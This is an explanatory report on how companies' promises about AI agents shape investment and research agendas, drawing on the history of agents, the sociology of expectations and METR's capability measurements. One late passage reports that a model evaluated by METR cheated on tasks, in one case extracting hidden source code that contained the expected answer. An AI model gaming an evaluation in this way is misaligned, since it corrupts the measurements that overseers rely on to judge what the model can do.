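# How industry promises about AI agents shape investment, research agendas and safety priorities

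## What AI agents are and what companies have promised about them

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, program code or email, with limited direction from a person. Since 2023, the companies that build agents, and those that sell chips and business software around them, have publicly claimed that agents will take on work that people now do for wages and that the business is worth trillions of dollars. In this report, a promise is a public claim like these by someone with a stake in the technology, often with a date or a sum of money.

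Sociologists of technology argue that promises have effects long before anyone can check them, because investors, buyers, researchers and governments have to make decisions in the meantime and rely partly on those promises. If so, what AI industry leaders said has influenced some of what the industry has built and some of the safety work it has or has not done. Safety work here means the research, testing, safeguards and disclosure that should keep AI systems from causing harm. A simpler explanation is that agents improved, and money and attention followed. Deciding between the two explanations requires a precise account of what an agent is and of who promised what, to whom and when.

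### How an agent works

A traveller who lives outside London might type one instruction to an AI agent: "Get me to Boston for a meeting on Tuesday morning, home by Friday, for under £900." The agent's software sends the instruction to a language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to produce more text, along with a description of each tool the model can use. The tools might be a flight search, the traveller's calendar and a browser that can fill in forms. The model writes a plan. A chatbot would then write an answer, but the agent's model writes a request to one of the tools, such as a search for Monday flights. Ordinary software runs the search and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes its next request using that result.

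The next request may be for Sunday flights if every Monday flight costs too much, or for another airline's site if the first one returns an error. Nobody scripted these changes in advance. The loop runs until the model signals that the job is done, the software reaches a limit on the number of rounds, or the agent reaches a step, such as payment, where its designers make it stop and ask.

The underlying design is fairly simple. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for programmers from the company behind the Claude models, describes agents as typically just language models using tools in a loop, with feedback from the environment. Each tool result gives the model real information it can use to correct itself, but this doesn't catch every error. If the model misreads the date of the meeting at the second step, the traveller can arrive a day late even if every later step goes smoothly.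 The guide warns about such compounding errors and about cost, and recommends extensive testing in a closed environment.

A chatbot built on the same model would have given the traveller a list of suggestions and left the booking to her. That difference also changes what can go wrong. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 agent products, points out that a chatbot often does harm when a person acts on its output, while an agent can do the harm directly.

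Older software could act too. A company's travel office might run a script that logs in to an airline's site every week and books the same seat. But a programmer fixed each step in advance, so the script fails if the airline redesigns its booking page. Anthropic's guide distinguishes this kind of automation from agents, even when the automation includes a language model. In what the guide calls a workflow, models and tools follow a path that a programmer has written in code, whereas in an agent the model decides what to do next. Although Anthropic sells the models, its guide advises customers to use the simplest arrangement that works, which may mean building no agentic system at all.

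Real products do not sort themselves so neatly. To decide what belonged in their catalogue, Staufer and colleagues declined to add a definition of their own to a field full of them, and instead required four properties together:

- autonomy, meaning that the system does most of a task independently and turns to the user for the critical decisions;
- goal complexity, which in practice meant taking a high-level goal and reliably making at least three tool calls on its own;
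- the power to change something in its environment, so that conversation alone was not enough;
- generality, or the ability to cope with vague instructions and new but related tasks.

Of 95 candidates, 30 passed this test and further tests for public availability and commercial weight. Twelve were chat applications with tools, five worked mainly through a browser, and 13 were business platforms. The business platforms are typically workflow builders in which some steps are agentic, so by Anthropic's distinction the largest group in the index consists of hybrids.

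Companies that sell agents have defined them even more loosely. Slashdot's *No One Knows What the Hell an AI Agent Is*, a digest of a March 2025 TechCrunch report, gives two definitions from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. A blog post defined agents as automated systems that accomplish tasks independently, while the developer documentation described them as language models "equipped with instructions and tools". The programmer Simon Willison (2025), who collects such definitions, records a third from October, when OpenAI told journalists that an agent does work independently on the user's behalf. Willison himself defines an agent as a language model calling tools in a loop to achieve a goal. Hannah Moran of Anthropic had offered nearly the same definition in May, at a developer conference where, by Willison's account, every talk had used the word dozens of times without usefully defining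 it. Fortune (2025) noted that products that had been "AI assistants" were becoming agents.

Because "agent" has more than one meaning, it is hard to tell exactly what companies are promising. A company can truthfully announce that it has shipped agents under one definition while its listeners assume another.

### The software agents of the 1990s

The term "agent" and much of the promise attached to it are older than language models. Software agents became fashionable around 1994, when the market research firm Ovum published a report entitled "Intelligent agents: the new revolution in software". Nwana (1996), in *Software Agents*, cites the firm's forecast that sales of agent software and products in the United States and Europe would grow from an estimated $476 million in 1995 to at least $3.9 billion by 2000. Nwana, a researcher at the British telephone company BT, thought such predictions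 were perhaps too optimistic, but on the same page he warned that any information business that did not invest in agents might be committing "commercial hara-kiri".

Timaite and Castelle's *Agents without Agency* attributes the timing partly to AI research, where people who built robots had grown tired of machines that worked only in carefully prepared rooms and wanted ones that could cope with change. The other part was the World Wide Web, which gave users more information than they could handle and gave researchers a problem for agents to solve. Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab told *Wired* in 1995 that agents were the only solution to the complexity of life online, a remark kept in Elon University's database of old predictions. She had a stake in being right because she was a founder of Firefly, one of the first companies to sell software that built profiles of its users, according to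 a biographical note in another Elon University entry.

The business magazine strategy+business named General Magic, a spin-off of Apple with AT&T and Motorola among its partners, as the corporate pioneer of agents, followed by IBM, Sun and Xerox. It also described a product called Electronic Workforce, which let employees look up their benefits by email or touch-tone telephone. Steve Steinberg put intelligent agents on *Wired*'s "Hype List" in 1994, in an entry that Elon University also preserves, and called them a dangerous idea to promote. He wrote that database companies had learned in the 1980s that customers expected too much when they were promised a program that understood plain English.

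In 1999, Nwana and a colleague, Ndumu, gave a gloomy assessment of the field in *A Perspective on Software Agents Research*. Their example was almost the same trip as the one above, from a town outside London to a city on the American East Coast. A personal travel agent in software would negotiate with the software of airlines, hotels and railways and produce an itinerary with little or no human help. Hardly any such system existed outside the laboratory, and they explained why. The agent needed to discover which services were available, but people still had to maintain the directories by hand. It also needed a common language to communicate with those services. The most serious obstacle was that both sides needed shared concepts, so that the airline's program would know what the "first leg" of a journey was. Web pages were little help because they were designed for human readers. According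 to Nwana and Ndumu, researchers had mostly neglected these obstacles and kept refining planning and coordination methods that were already fairly good.

The promises about agents became more modest. Maes had described an assistant that would watch the user work, learn her habits and suggest better ways of working. Nwana and Ndumu wrote that this idea had been "quietly dropped" in favour of programs that recommended films and CDs based on a profile. They also complained of "re-labelling", the use of the new name for old techniques. Techdirt's *Return of the Intelligent Agents*, a blog post from June 2000, said most agents were limited to comparison shopping. The argument over what had happened went on for years. Hendler (2007), in *Where Are All the Intelligent Agents?*, saw much talk and few real-world implementations, while McBurney and Luck (2007) replied in *The Agents Are All Busy Doing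 Stuff!* that agent technologies were pervasive. They could both be right, because there was no agreed test for what counted as an agent.

One of the obstacles on Nwana and Ndumu's list has largely gone. A language model can read a web page written for people, and it can understand a term like "the first leg of a journey" without a committee defining it first. Whatever their other faults, the newer promises therefore rest on a technical change that the older ones lacked.

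### The promises since 2023

The current round of promises about AI agents started with demonstrations in spring 2023, when developers outside the large AI companies published two free programs, Auto-GPT and BabyAGI. A user typed in a goal, and the program fed a language model's output back to it so that the model split the goal into smaller tasks and worked through them. The audience was mostly other programmers. Neither program came with a formal forecast, though the name BabyAGI hinted at one. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, loosely a machine that can match people across most intellectual work.

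In December 2024 Google presented Gemini 2.0 as a model built for a "new agentic era". In *Introducing Gemini 2.0*, chief executive Sundar Pichai told users and developers that agentic models could "think multiple steps ahead, and take action on your behalf, with your supervision", and that they would bring Google closer to a "universal assistant". The need for supervision is a real restriction, and Google was similarly careful in the rest of the announcement. It described prototypes, including Project Mariner, which worked inside a web browser and scored 83.5% on WebVoyager, a test of tasks on real websites. Google added that Mariner was slow and not always accurate, and that it asked the user to confirm before buying anything. The company gave no date for the universal assistant.

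Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on his personal blog on 6 January 2025 that "in 2025, we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and that they would "materially change the output of companies" (Altman, 2025). In April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT, he had imagined an "AI office worker" that takes requests in ordinary language. His 2025 post added the year and the claim about companies' output.

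Altman had written that agents "may" join the workforce. About a day later, on 7 January, NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* (2025) reported that he had predicted they "will", and the Slashdot digest also used "will" in March. Even critics strengthened the claim. Timaite and Castelle write that Altman said agents joining the workforce as virtual employees would lead to "great, broadly-distributed outcomes", but he used that phrase in the next sentence, about putting good tools in people's hands. The promise that circulated was therefore firmer than the one Altman made, and he was only partly responsible for the difference.

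On the same 6 January, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the company whose chips run most of these models, gave the opening keynote at CES, the consumer electronics show in Las Vegas, to an audience that NVIDIA (2025) put at more than 6,000. Huang announced that "the age of AI Agentics is here", called agents "the new digital workforce" and "a multi-trillion-dollar opportunity", and predicted that every company's IT department would become "the HR department of AI agents" (Seipel, 2025). He also launched a new line of processors in the keynote. The multi-trillion figure came with no year and no indication of whose revenue it referred to.

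Other software companies also began to describe agents as labour. By March 2025, according to Slashdot, Marc Benioff of Salesforce, which sells sales and customer-service software to businesses, had said his company meant to become "the number one provider of digital labor in the world". Satya Nadella of Microsoft had predicted that agents would replace some kinds of knowledge work. Both men were addressing their existing customers, who were also employers.

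Altman returned to the subject in February, in an essay that is more specific and more modest than the line that made the headlines. He asked readers to imagine a software engineering agent that can eventually do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience at a top company can do, on tasks lasting up to a couple of days. The agent would need a lot of supervision and would be "surprisingly bad" at some things. He then asked them to imagine a thousand such agents, or a million, in every field of knowledge work. The essay doesn't say when any of this would happen, but in June he gave dates again. He wrote that agents capable of real cognitive work had arrived in 2025, that 2026 would likely bring systems that arrive at novel insights, and that 2027 might bring robots that do tasks in the physical world.

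By then "the year of agents" had become a slogan for 2025. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* (Zvi) attributes it to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, among others. The best-known objection came from Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder. In an October 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why he expected a decade of agents and not a year of them. Karpathy thought that agents were not yet intelligent enough and that the missing pieces would take about ten years. *As workers fear for AI job cuts, Open AI co-founder says AI* (Coacci, 2025) presented this to *Fortune* readers as good news for employees worried about their jobs.

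Much of the disagreement was over what "agent" meant. Willison had accepted 2025 as the year of agents only the day before he heard the interview. In a blog entry on it, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), he noticed that Karpathy was using a different definition, in which an agent was "almost like an employee or an intern" whom one might hire. Models that call tools in a loop were plainly in use by October 2025. An artificial colleague that could be given a job like a new recruit was much harder to achieve, but talk of agents joining the workforce had led people to expect one. Karpathy's view of the tools themselves soon improved, according to the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who says that Karpathy called agents "slop" in October and within two months was describing them as "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession".

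Eric Siegel, a consultant who helps companies deploy machine learning, went further than Karpathy. In *Agentic AI Is The New Vaporware*, published in Machine Learning Times, he argued that "agentic" refers to no particular technical advance and no new purpose, because people have always built machines to do things for them. He is right about the purpose, as the 1990s show, but he overstates the technical point. The loop described above is a simple but definite method that separates an agent from both a chatbot and a script. His criticism applies better to the many products that are called agentic but don't use this method.

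In 2026, companies again promised people a personal assistant, with OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, both consumer products. The industry had moved from promising employers agents that would do employees' work to promising individuals help with their own errands, which is close to Maes's original idea.

### Three kinds of promise

Some of these statements are about replacing labour, with agents doing work that people are now paid to do. Examples are Huang's digital workforce, Benioff's digital labour and Nadella's prediction about knowledge work. A "virtual co-worker" suggests an addition to the staff, "replace" suggests a reduction, and "digital labor" can mean either. That ambiguity is useful to a company that has to sell to managers without alarming the people they manage. Checking these promises would require looking at jobs, wages and what firms produce, which also change for many other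 reasons.

Promises about market size look more exact than they are, because the sums measure different things. In the 1990s, Ovum forecast sales. The consultancy McKinsey estimates that agents could automate $2.9 trillion of economic value in the United States by 2030, a figure that Staufer and colleagues cite with a warning about hype and conflicts of interest. This estimate measures the value of work, and the companies selling agents might collect only a small part of it, since competition could push the price of an agent far below the wage it saves. It is unclear whether Huang's trillions refer to sales or to the value of work.

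The remaining kind of promise is that agents will have a particular capability by a particular date. Examples include Altman's predictions for 2026 and 2027 and the goal some companies have since set of building an automated AI researcher. Karpathy's estimate of a decade has the same form, although he offered it as a correction. This kind of promise is the easiest to test, provided that the speaker has specified what would count as success, which "join the workforce" leaves unclear.

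A single sentence often makes more than one kind of promise. Altman's January 2025 statement made a claim about labour and gave a date, and Huang combined a claim about labour with one about money. The kinds are still worth separating because one can fail while another comes true. Agents might gain a promised ability on schedule while employers keep all their staff. A market forecast can come true just because sellers relabel existing products as agents, much as one of the papers that Nwana reviewed in 1996 counted automatic fax redial as an agent.

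## How a promise about a technology can change what happens

An investor who hears a promise about AI agents may have to decide this month whether to back a start-up, and a manager may have to settle next year's hiring. Both act on an expectation, a belief about the technology's future. Researchers in the sociology of expectations study how such beliefs affect decisions in the present, and they focus less on whether a forecast was right than on what people did because of it.

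### From promise to requirement

In *Promising technology*, Van Lente (1993) argued that promises become requirements, so a team has to make a technology do what somebody said it could do. Other scholars adopted this idea as the promise-requirement cycle, which can be illustrated with a coding agent.

Suppose the head of a software company announces that its agent will soon do the work of a junior programmer. The promise is vague, which helps it spread. An investor can take it to mean lower costs, while a programmer can take it to mean less time spent maintaining old systems. The project gets attention and a first budget.

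The funders then want to know what their money will buy, and after some argument the board agrees on a target. By September, the agent should be able to take a written bug report, find the fault in a program of 100,000 lines and repair it without breaking anything else, six times out of ten. A large customer adds that none of its code may leave the customer's own computers. The announcement contained none of these details, but the engineers now plan their weeks around them, and a researcher who would rather study something else has to justify it.

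In September the engineers run the test, and the agent repairs four bugs in ten. Sponsors often tolerate a gap like this, especially if the figure a year earlier was one in ten. The company now promises that the agent will work "alongside" junior programmers, or that it will replace them a year later than planned. If the agent had repaired nine bugs in ten, the company might have started to talk about senior programmers. The company then sets new targets to match the revised promise, and the cycle repeats.

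Until the technology is tested, the promise also protects the project from people who would rather spend the money elsewhere. Van Lente saw this in a research project at the company AKZO, where expectations both shaped the research agenda and protected the project. He followed the same process on a larger scale in membrane technology, where a community formed around a technology that was still only a possibility, and in the worldwide race for high-definition television. In a race, one company's promise can become a requirement for its competitors, as when a board reads about a rival's coding agent and asks for one of its own.

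The cycle depends on somebody checking the results, but some promises are too vague to check. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) uses the term "deep hype" for promises to transform civilisation at some undefined point in the distant future. These promises set no deadline that a company could be embarrassed to miss, so they can go on attracting money for years. The paper is theoretical and draws on statements by industry leaders, so it is better evidence of how such promises work as rhetoric than of how much investment they brought in.

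### Who promises and who chooses

Hype is a surge of attention and strong claims that runs ahead of the evidence, whether or not the claims turn out to be true. Van Lente's later paper, *Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations* (2012), is the usual source for the idea that hype gives a young technology legitimacy, direction and coordination.

A promise about a technology can give it legitimacy, so a manager can ask for an agent budget without first having to prove that agents are worth discussing. It can give research a direction, so a laboratory with forty possible projects has a reason to pick the one about repairing code. It can also help a chip maker, a cloud company and a university department that trains engineers coordinate their plans without ever signing an agreement, if they all expect the same future. But people who funded a project because of the hype want something in return,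 and those with weak ties to it can leave quickly.

Bakker and Budde (2012), in *Technological hype and disappointment*, distinguish enactors, who develop and promote a technology, from selectors, who choose whether to support it. Hype can end a waiting game, in which each company holds back until others commit. In their example, hydrogen and fuel cells, hype led companies to compete both in engineering and in the claims they made. One organisation can be both an enactor and a selector. A software company that buys a language model is a selector when it deals with the model's developer and an enactor when it sells the finished agent.

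Selectors, who choose which technologies to support, have little evidence to go on before a market exists. *Arenas of expectations for hydrogen technologies*, a study of metal hydrides for storing hydrogen in cars, describes how they compare the claims of enactors, who promote the technologies, while performance and cost are still uncertain. Selectors don't accept every claim. According to *Credible expectations* (2012), claims in the US Department of Energy's hydrogen programme were credible when they rested on recent progress and a well-supported path to the remaining goals, and technologies that lost credibility also lost their place in the programme. For a coding agent, a credible claim would need a better test result than last year's and a believable plan for the bugs the agent still can't fix.

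Bakker and Budde found that when the hydrogen hype ended, the disappointment mostly affected places where people had not turned high expectations into stable institutions and long-term commitments. The effects of a promise can outlast people's belief in it. For example, a company that has signed a ten-year electricity contract for a data centre still has to pay for it after its directors lose their enthusiasm.

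### Hype, bubbles and shared visions

People often use "hype" and "bubble" as if they meant the same thing. In a bubble, the price of an asset rises far above what the asset is worth and then collapses. Bubbles involve hype, but hype can also fade slowly or prove justified, without a crash. Talk of a "year of agents" is hype. It would be part of a bubble if investors bid up shares in agent companies mainly in the hope of selling them to somebody else for more. (The consultancy Gartner's "hype cycle" chart adds a recovery after the disappointment, which real technologies do not reliably follow.)

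Charles Ponzi's scheme in Boston is probably the purest bubble on record, and *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) uses it as a natural experiment. Ponzi promised investors 50% in 45 days from trading in postal coupons, a trade he never attempted. By January 1920, 17 people had put in about $100 each. He paid them out of later deposits, they told their friends, and in July about 20,000 people invested. For a few months the belief in high returns produced high returns, but the money built nothing, so the scheme depended on an endless supply of new investors. An agent company is different if its investors' money pays for research that makes agents better. Checking this requires looking at the research, because a share price can rise whether or not the agents improve.

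A shared vision of society is broader than hype and usually lasts longer. Scholars of science and technology call it a sociotechnical imaginary, meaning a widely shared picture of a desirable future that institutions support. An example would be a country where software does the routine office work and people have more free time. Someone who shares that vision has a view about how people ought to live, while someone caught up in hype may only fear missing out. The vision can stay the same after excitement about one year's agents fades.

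### Predictions that change their own outcome

Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to act in a way that makes it true. His example was a fictional bank that was sound in 1932 until a rumour spread that it was insolvent. Depositors queued to withdraw their savings, the queue frightened others, and the bank failed. Merton contrasted this with predictions about Halley's comet, which have no effect on its orbit. He noted that self-fulfilling prophecies are hard to expose because "the prophet will cite the actual course of events as proof". He called the opposite a "suicidal prophecy", a prediction that changes people's behaviour so that it fails to come true. A warning that leads people to avert the danger is one example, although a warning about a powerful technology can also create hype for it.

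A promise about agents doesn't quite fit Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy, because it may be neither true nor false when somebody makes it. Biggs avoids this problem by asking whether the outcome would have changed if people had believed something else. He also requires that at least some of the people involved mistake the cause and think their belief merely reflected the facts. Many technology investors understand that confidence brings in money, so they may not be taking part in a self-fulfilling prophecy on Biggs's strict definition, but his question about the outcome still applies to them.

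Economic sociologists have a broader term, "performative", which they borrowed from the philosopher J. L. Austin. Someone who says "I do" at a wedding is getting married, not reporting on a marriage. MacKenzie (2006), in *Is Economics Performative?*, explains that economics is performative if it "does things" as well as describing an economy. In his book *An Engine, Not a Camera*, published the same year, he sorted the possibilities into types, which apply equally well to a promise about agents:

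- Generic performativity: people use the idea in practice, as when a bank puts agents into its annual plan.
- Effective performativity: using the idea makes a difference, as when the bank moves money from hiring to software.
- Barnesian performativity, named after the sociologist Barry Barnes: the difference makes the world more like the idea. The bank's money pays for improvements, and the agents become able to do the work.
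- Counterperformativity: the difference makes the world less like the idea.

MacKenzie's main case was the Black–Scholes model, a formula for pricing options, which are contracts that give their holder the right to buy or sell something at a fixed price. Prices on the Chicago options exchange matched the formula poorly when trading began in 1973. They matched it much better after traders began carrying sheets of prices calculated from it, although cheaper trading in those years also brought the market closer to the formula's assumptions.

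His example of the reverse was portfolio insurance, a strategy based on the same theory, in which funds sold automatically as share prices fell. The theory assumed that these sales would not move the market. By October 1987 so many funds were using the strategy that their sales did move it, though economists still dispute how much they added to that month's crash. MacKenzie and Bamford argue in *Counterperformativity* that this differs from ordinary failure, because using the model creates the facts that contradict it. Something similar could happen with agents. If employers believed that agents would soon replace junior programmers and stopped training any, there might be nobody left who could check the agents' work, and the agents would become less useful.

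The idea has its critics. *MacKenzie's Engine* (Healy, 2006) points out that an economy consists of things people do, so ideas always help to make it in a trivial sense. At the other extreme is the claim, which MacKenzie himself called "crude", that any formula would have come true if important enough people had proposed it. The interesting cases lie in between, and even MacKenzie's admirers place them differently. *The Scottish Verdict* (Healy, 2009), a review of MacKenzie's book, quotes endorsements from its jacket. One scholar wrote that finance theory was "intertwined" with markets, while another made the much stronger claim that economic theory had "succeeded in shaping" them.

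Another objection is to the word "performativity" itself. Mäki argues in *Saving Austin from MacKenzie* that Austin's bride or groom creates a marriage by speaking, while an economic theory changes a market only by causing people to act differently. He is right, and the same is true of promises about technology. A chief executive's prediction that jobs will disappear can cause job losses only by changing what people do, so a claim that it did needs the same kind of evidence as any other causal claim.

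### A model of belief and investment

An invented model helps to show when a promise would matter. Let *b*, a number from 0 to 1, be investors' belief that a technology will succeed. They invest *I* = 100*b*, say in millions of pounds, so total confidence brings in £100 million. The chance of success depends on the money:

*p* = *I*² / (*I*² + 1600)

An investment of £10 million gives about a 6% chance of success, £40 million gives an even chance, and even £100 million gives only 86%. Suppose also that investors learn the real chance from demonstrations and tests, and adopt it as their belief in the next round.

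Belief stops changing only when it equals the chance it produces. Substituting 100*b* for *I* gives *b* = *b*² / (*b*² + 0.16). One solution is *b* = 0, where nobody invests and the technology has no chance of working. When *b* is not 0, dividing both sides by *b* and rearranging gives *b*² − *b* + 0.16 = 0, so *b* is 0.2 or 0.8. A belief of 0.8, for example, brings in £80 million, which produces a chance of 0.8.

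When investors believe the chance of success is between 0.2 and 0.8, the actual chance is higher than they believe, so their belief rises. When they believe it is below 0.2, the actual chance is lower than they believe, so their belief falls. The table shows two groups of investors who differ only in how hopeful they are at the start.

| Round | Belief, starting at 0.3 | Investment (£m) | Belief, starting at 0.1 | Investment (£m) |
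|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 30 | 0.10 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 36 | 0.06 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 45 | 0.02 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 56 | 0.003 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 66 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 8 | 0.79 | 79 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

With the same technology, the hopeful group ends up at 0.8 and the gloomy group at 0, and both can say afterwards that events proved them right. A belief of 0.2 is a tipping point. Investors who hold exactly that belief have no reason to change it, but a slight push up sends them towards success and a slight push down towards failure.

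A promise that raises belief from 0.1 to 0.3 therefore decides the outcome. But one that raises it from 0.3 to 0.6 only makes investors reach the same outcome sooner, and one that raises it from 0.05 to 0.15 only slightly delays the point when the money runs out. Even if some promises can change the outcome, most may not, and the boldest promise is not necessarily one that does.

All of this depends on how spending affects the chance of success. Suppose instead that the chance is 0.1 whatever anyone spends, because the problem is too hard. Investors who start out believing the chance is 0.3 put in £30 million, then cut their spending to £10 million when they learn the real chance. If the chance is 0.8 whatever anyone spends, because another field is about to supply the last missing piece, the same investors raise their spending from £30 million to £80 million once they find out.

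| How money affects success | Final chance if belief starts at 0.1 | Final chance if a promise lifts it to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Money helps, as in the formula | 0 | 0.8 |
| Money makes no difference and success is unlikely | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Money makes no difference and success is likely | 0.8 | 0.8 |

A historian may know only that a company made a bold promise, that investment grew and that the technology worked. The promise might have caused the success, or the success might have been coming anyway. If the historian began by treating all three rows as equally likely, the success should raise the probabilities of "money helps" and "success was likely anyway" from 33% to about 47% each, and lower the probability of the remaining row to about 6%. The success is good evidence that the technology was not hopeless. It also makes it more likely that money helped, and so that the promise mattered,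 but it raises the probability that success was coming anyway by the same amount, so the historian still can't tell which happened.

### What would show that a promise caused a success

The best evidence comes from cases where beliefs about a technology change for reasons unrelated to its quality. Biggs describes an experiment in which Salganik and Watts offered unknown songs on a website and showed visitors how often other people had downloaded each one. Partway through, they reversed the ranking, so the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. The false ranking had a large effect, raising downloads of the worst songs and lowering downloads of the best. Quality still mattered, however, and the very best songs climbed back over time.

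Nobody can experiment on an industry by changing a promise while keeping the technology the same, but accidents sometimes come close. Altman said that agents "may" join the workforce, and NDTV and others reported that they "will", which strengthened the promise without changing the agents. If some investors had read only the stronger version and others only the weaker one, comparing what they did next could have shown whether the wording mattered. But both versions reached everyone at about the same time.

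A cleaner comparison would take two teams with equally good agents, one of which received a burst of publicity for an irrelevant reason, such as a famous guest at its launch. That team should raise more money and, if money helps, later build the better agent. If success is coming anyway, the two teams should do equally well, and if the problem is too hard, both should usually fail however much the publicized team spends. Where no such pair exists, the order of events can still offer some evidence. If test scores were already rising at the same rate before the promise and the money arrived, that would suggest neither had much effect.

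Evidence of this kind is important because, as Biggs points out, Merton's parable seems so obviously right that people rarely ask how often it happens. Economic historians who studied bank records from the 1930s, including those from the Chicago panic of 1932, found that the banks that failed had been weaker beforehand than those that survived. Runs did force some sound banks to suspend withdrawals for a while, but there is little evidence that they often destroyed solvent ones. Research on teachers also suggests that a self-fulfilling prophecy can be real and still explain only a small part of what happens. When experimenters told teachers that randomly chosen pupils had great potential, those pupils went on to score somewhat higher in tests, but outside experiments, teachers' expectations are mostly accurate.

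An outside factor may also drive both expectations about a technology and what happens to it. *Biomass boom or bubble?* (2016) traces expectations about advanced biomass gasification, a way of getting energy from plant matter, through two rounds of hype and disappointment since the late 1970s. These expectations mainly followed changes in the wider context, with less influence from technical progress or earlier expectations.

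### Objections to the theory

A sceptic might complain that the sociology of expectations fits any outcome. If agents succeed, the promise fulfilled itself, and if they fail, the hype led to disappointment or the promise undermined itself. Some of the early research is open to this complaint because it described ambitious visions and largely assumed they would come about. The best reply is to make narrower claims. If van Lente is right, engineers' targets should appear after the promise, resemble it, and change when the company revises it. Minutes and budgets could show otherwise, for instance that the engineers were already working towards the same targets a year before the announcement. This makes it possible to test the claim that promises shape budgets and research plans. The larger claim, that they decide whether a technology succeeds, still needs the comparisons described above.

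Critics also complain that researchers choose memorable cases, which tend to be successes. This is only partly fair, since the hydrogen and biomass studies both deal with disappointment. A more serious problem is that researchers overlook technologies that succeeded without much hype. In the 1980s, politicians and newspapers constantly discussed industrial robots but hardly mentioned programmable logic controllers, the devices that run factory machinery, which arguably changed manufacturing more. A researcher who starts from famous promises will never come across the controllers, and will therefore overestimate how much a technology needs a promise.

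Hype may also help people learn what a technology can do. Anna Brattström and Hassan Hamadi analysed 200,000 posts on X from the first five months after the launch of ChatGPT, in which people called it everything from nonsense to a revolution. The University of St Andrews' *Don't believe the GenAI hype* (2026) reports their finding that the discussion became more moderate as users compared what the tool could and could not do, and that the wildest predictions dropped out while interest stayed high. This resembles the step in the model where investors discover the real chance of success, but here the public discovered it quickly and for free.

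Brattström argues that this unusual pattern arose because anyone could use ChatGPT straight away. The same is true of a consumer agent that books flights, and its users will soon post about its mistakes. But outsiders cannot try an agent that processes insurance claims inside one company. They see the seller's demonstration and perhaps a quotation from a satisfied customer, and employees who know about the failures may not be free to discuss them. The finding gives less reason to expect that promises about agents at work, which attract the largest sums, will be corrected quickly.

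### Whether hype is useful or harmful

Some researchers now want hype studies to be a distinct field, and they ask their colleagues to study hype without presuming that it is false. They argue that people have to believe in a new technology before there can be evidence for it, because someone must fund a machine before anyone can collect data on its performance. They also draw on the economist Albert Hirschman, who thought that people often start difficult projects only because they underestimate the difficulties, and then find solutions because they have gone too far to stop. On this view, exaggeration can be productive, and researchers should determine case by case whether it was.

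Other writers see mainly harm. The historian Lee Vinsel has argued that the obsession with innovation draws money and respect away from maintaining things people already depend on. Jeffrey Funk, who studies the economics of new technology, points to the losses of heavily promoted start-ups. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that AI hype gives employers an excuse to replace people with inferior software. An employee can therefore lose her job to an agent that turns out not to work as promised.

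The two camps disagree partly about facts. If money helps, a promise that lifts belief past the tipping point produces a technology that would otherwise not exist. If the problem is too hard, the same promise costs investors an extra £20 million in the first round and produces nothing. Hirschman's argument works best for projects where money helps, and Funk's for projects where the problem is too hard. Even a success would not answer Vinsel's objection that the money had other uses, or the objections of people who bore the costs without any say in the decision.

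A researcher can reasonably stay neutral about whether a promise is true when tracing who made it and who acted on it. The researcher can't stay neutral when asking what difference the promise made, because the answer depends on what the technology could have done without the promise.

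## What agents have delivered so far

AI agents improved very fast in 2026, especially at writing software. Where agents can already do the work, investors and customers may be responding mainly to what they see rather than to hype. Hype explains more where money and staff went to agents long before they could do the work, or to tasks they still do badly. To tell these cases apart, we need to know what agents could do and when.

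### Longer software tasks

The most widely quoted measure is the "time horizon" from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced it. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An agent then tries each task six times. Its chance of success usually falls as the human time rises, so METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length, in human time, at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a person two hours, although the agent usually works several times faster.

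METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. By January 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at about five hours. That month Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. METR later estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after its predecessor. In early March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already felt much too conservative.

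By then METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. The 95% interval around the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and in May METR warned that its task suite could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such runs.

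METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is about 17 times GPT-5's horizon, or just over four doublings. The comparison is rough because METR changed the tasks in between, but the growth would be fast under any plausible correction.

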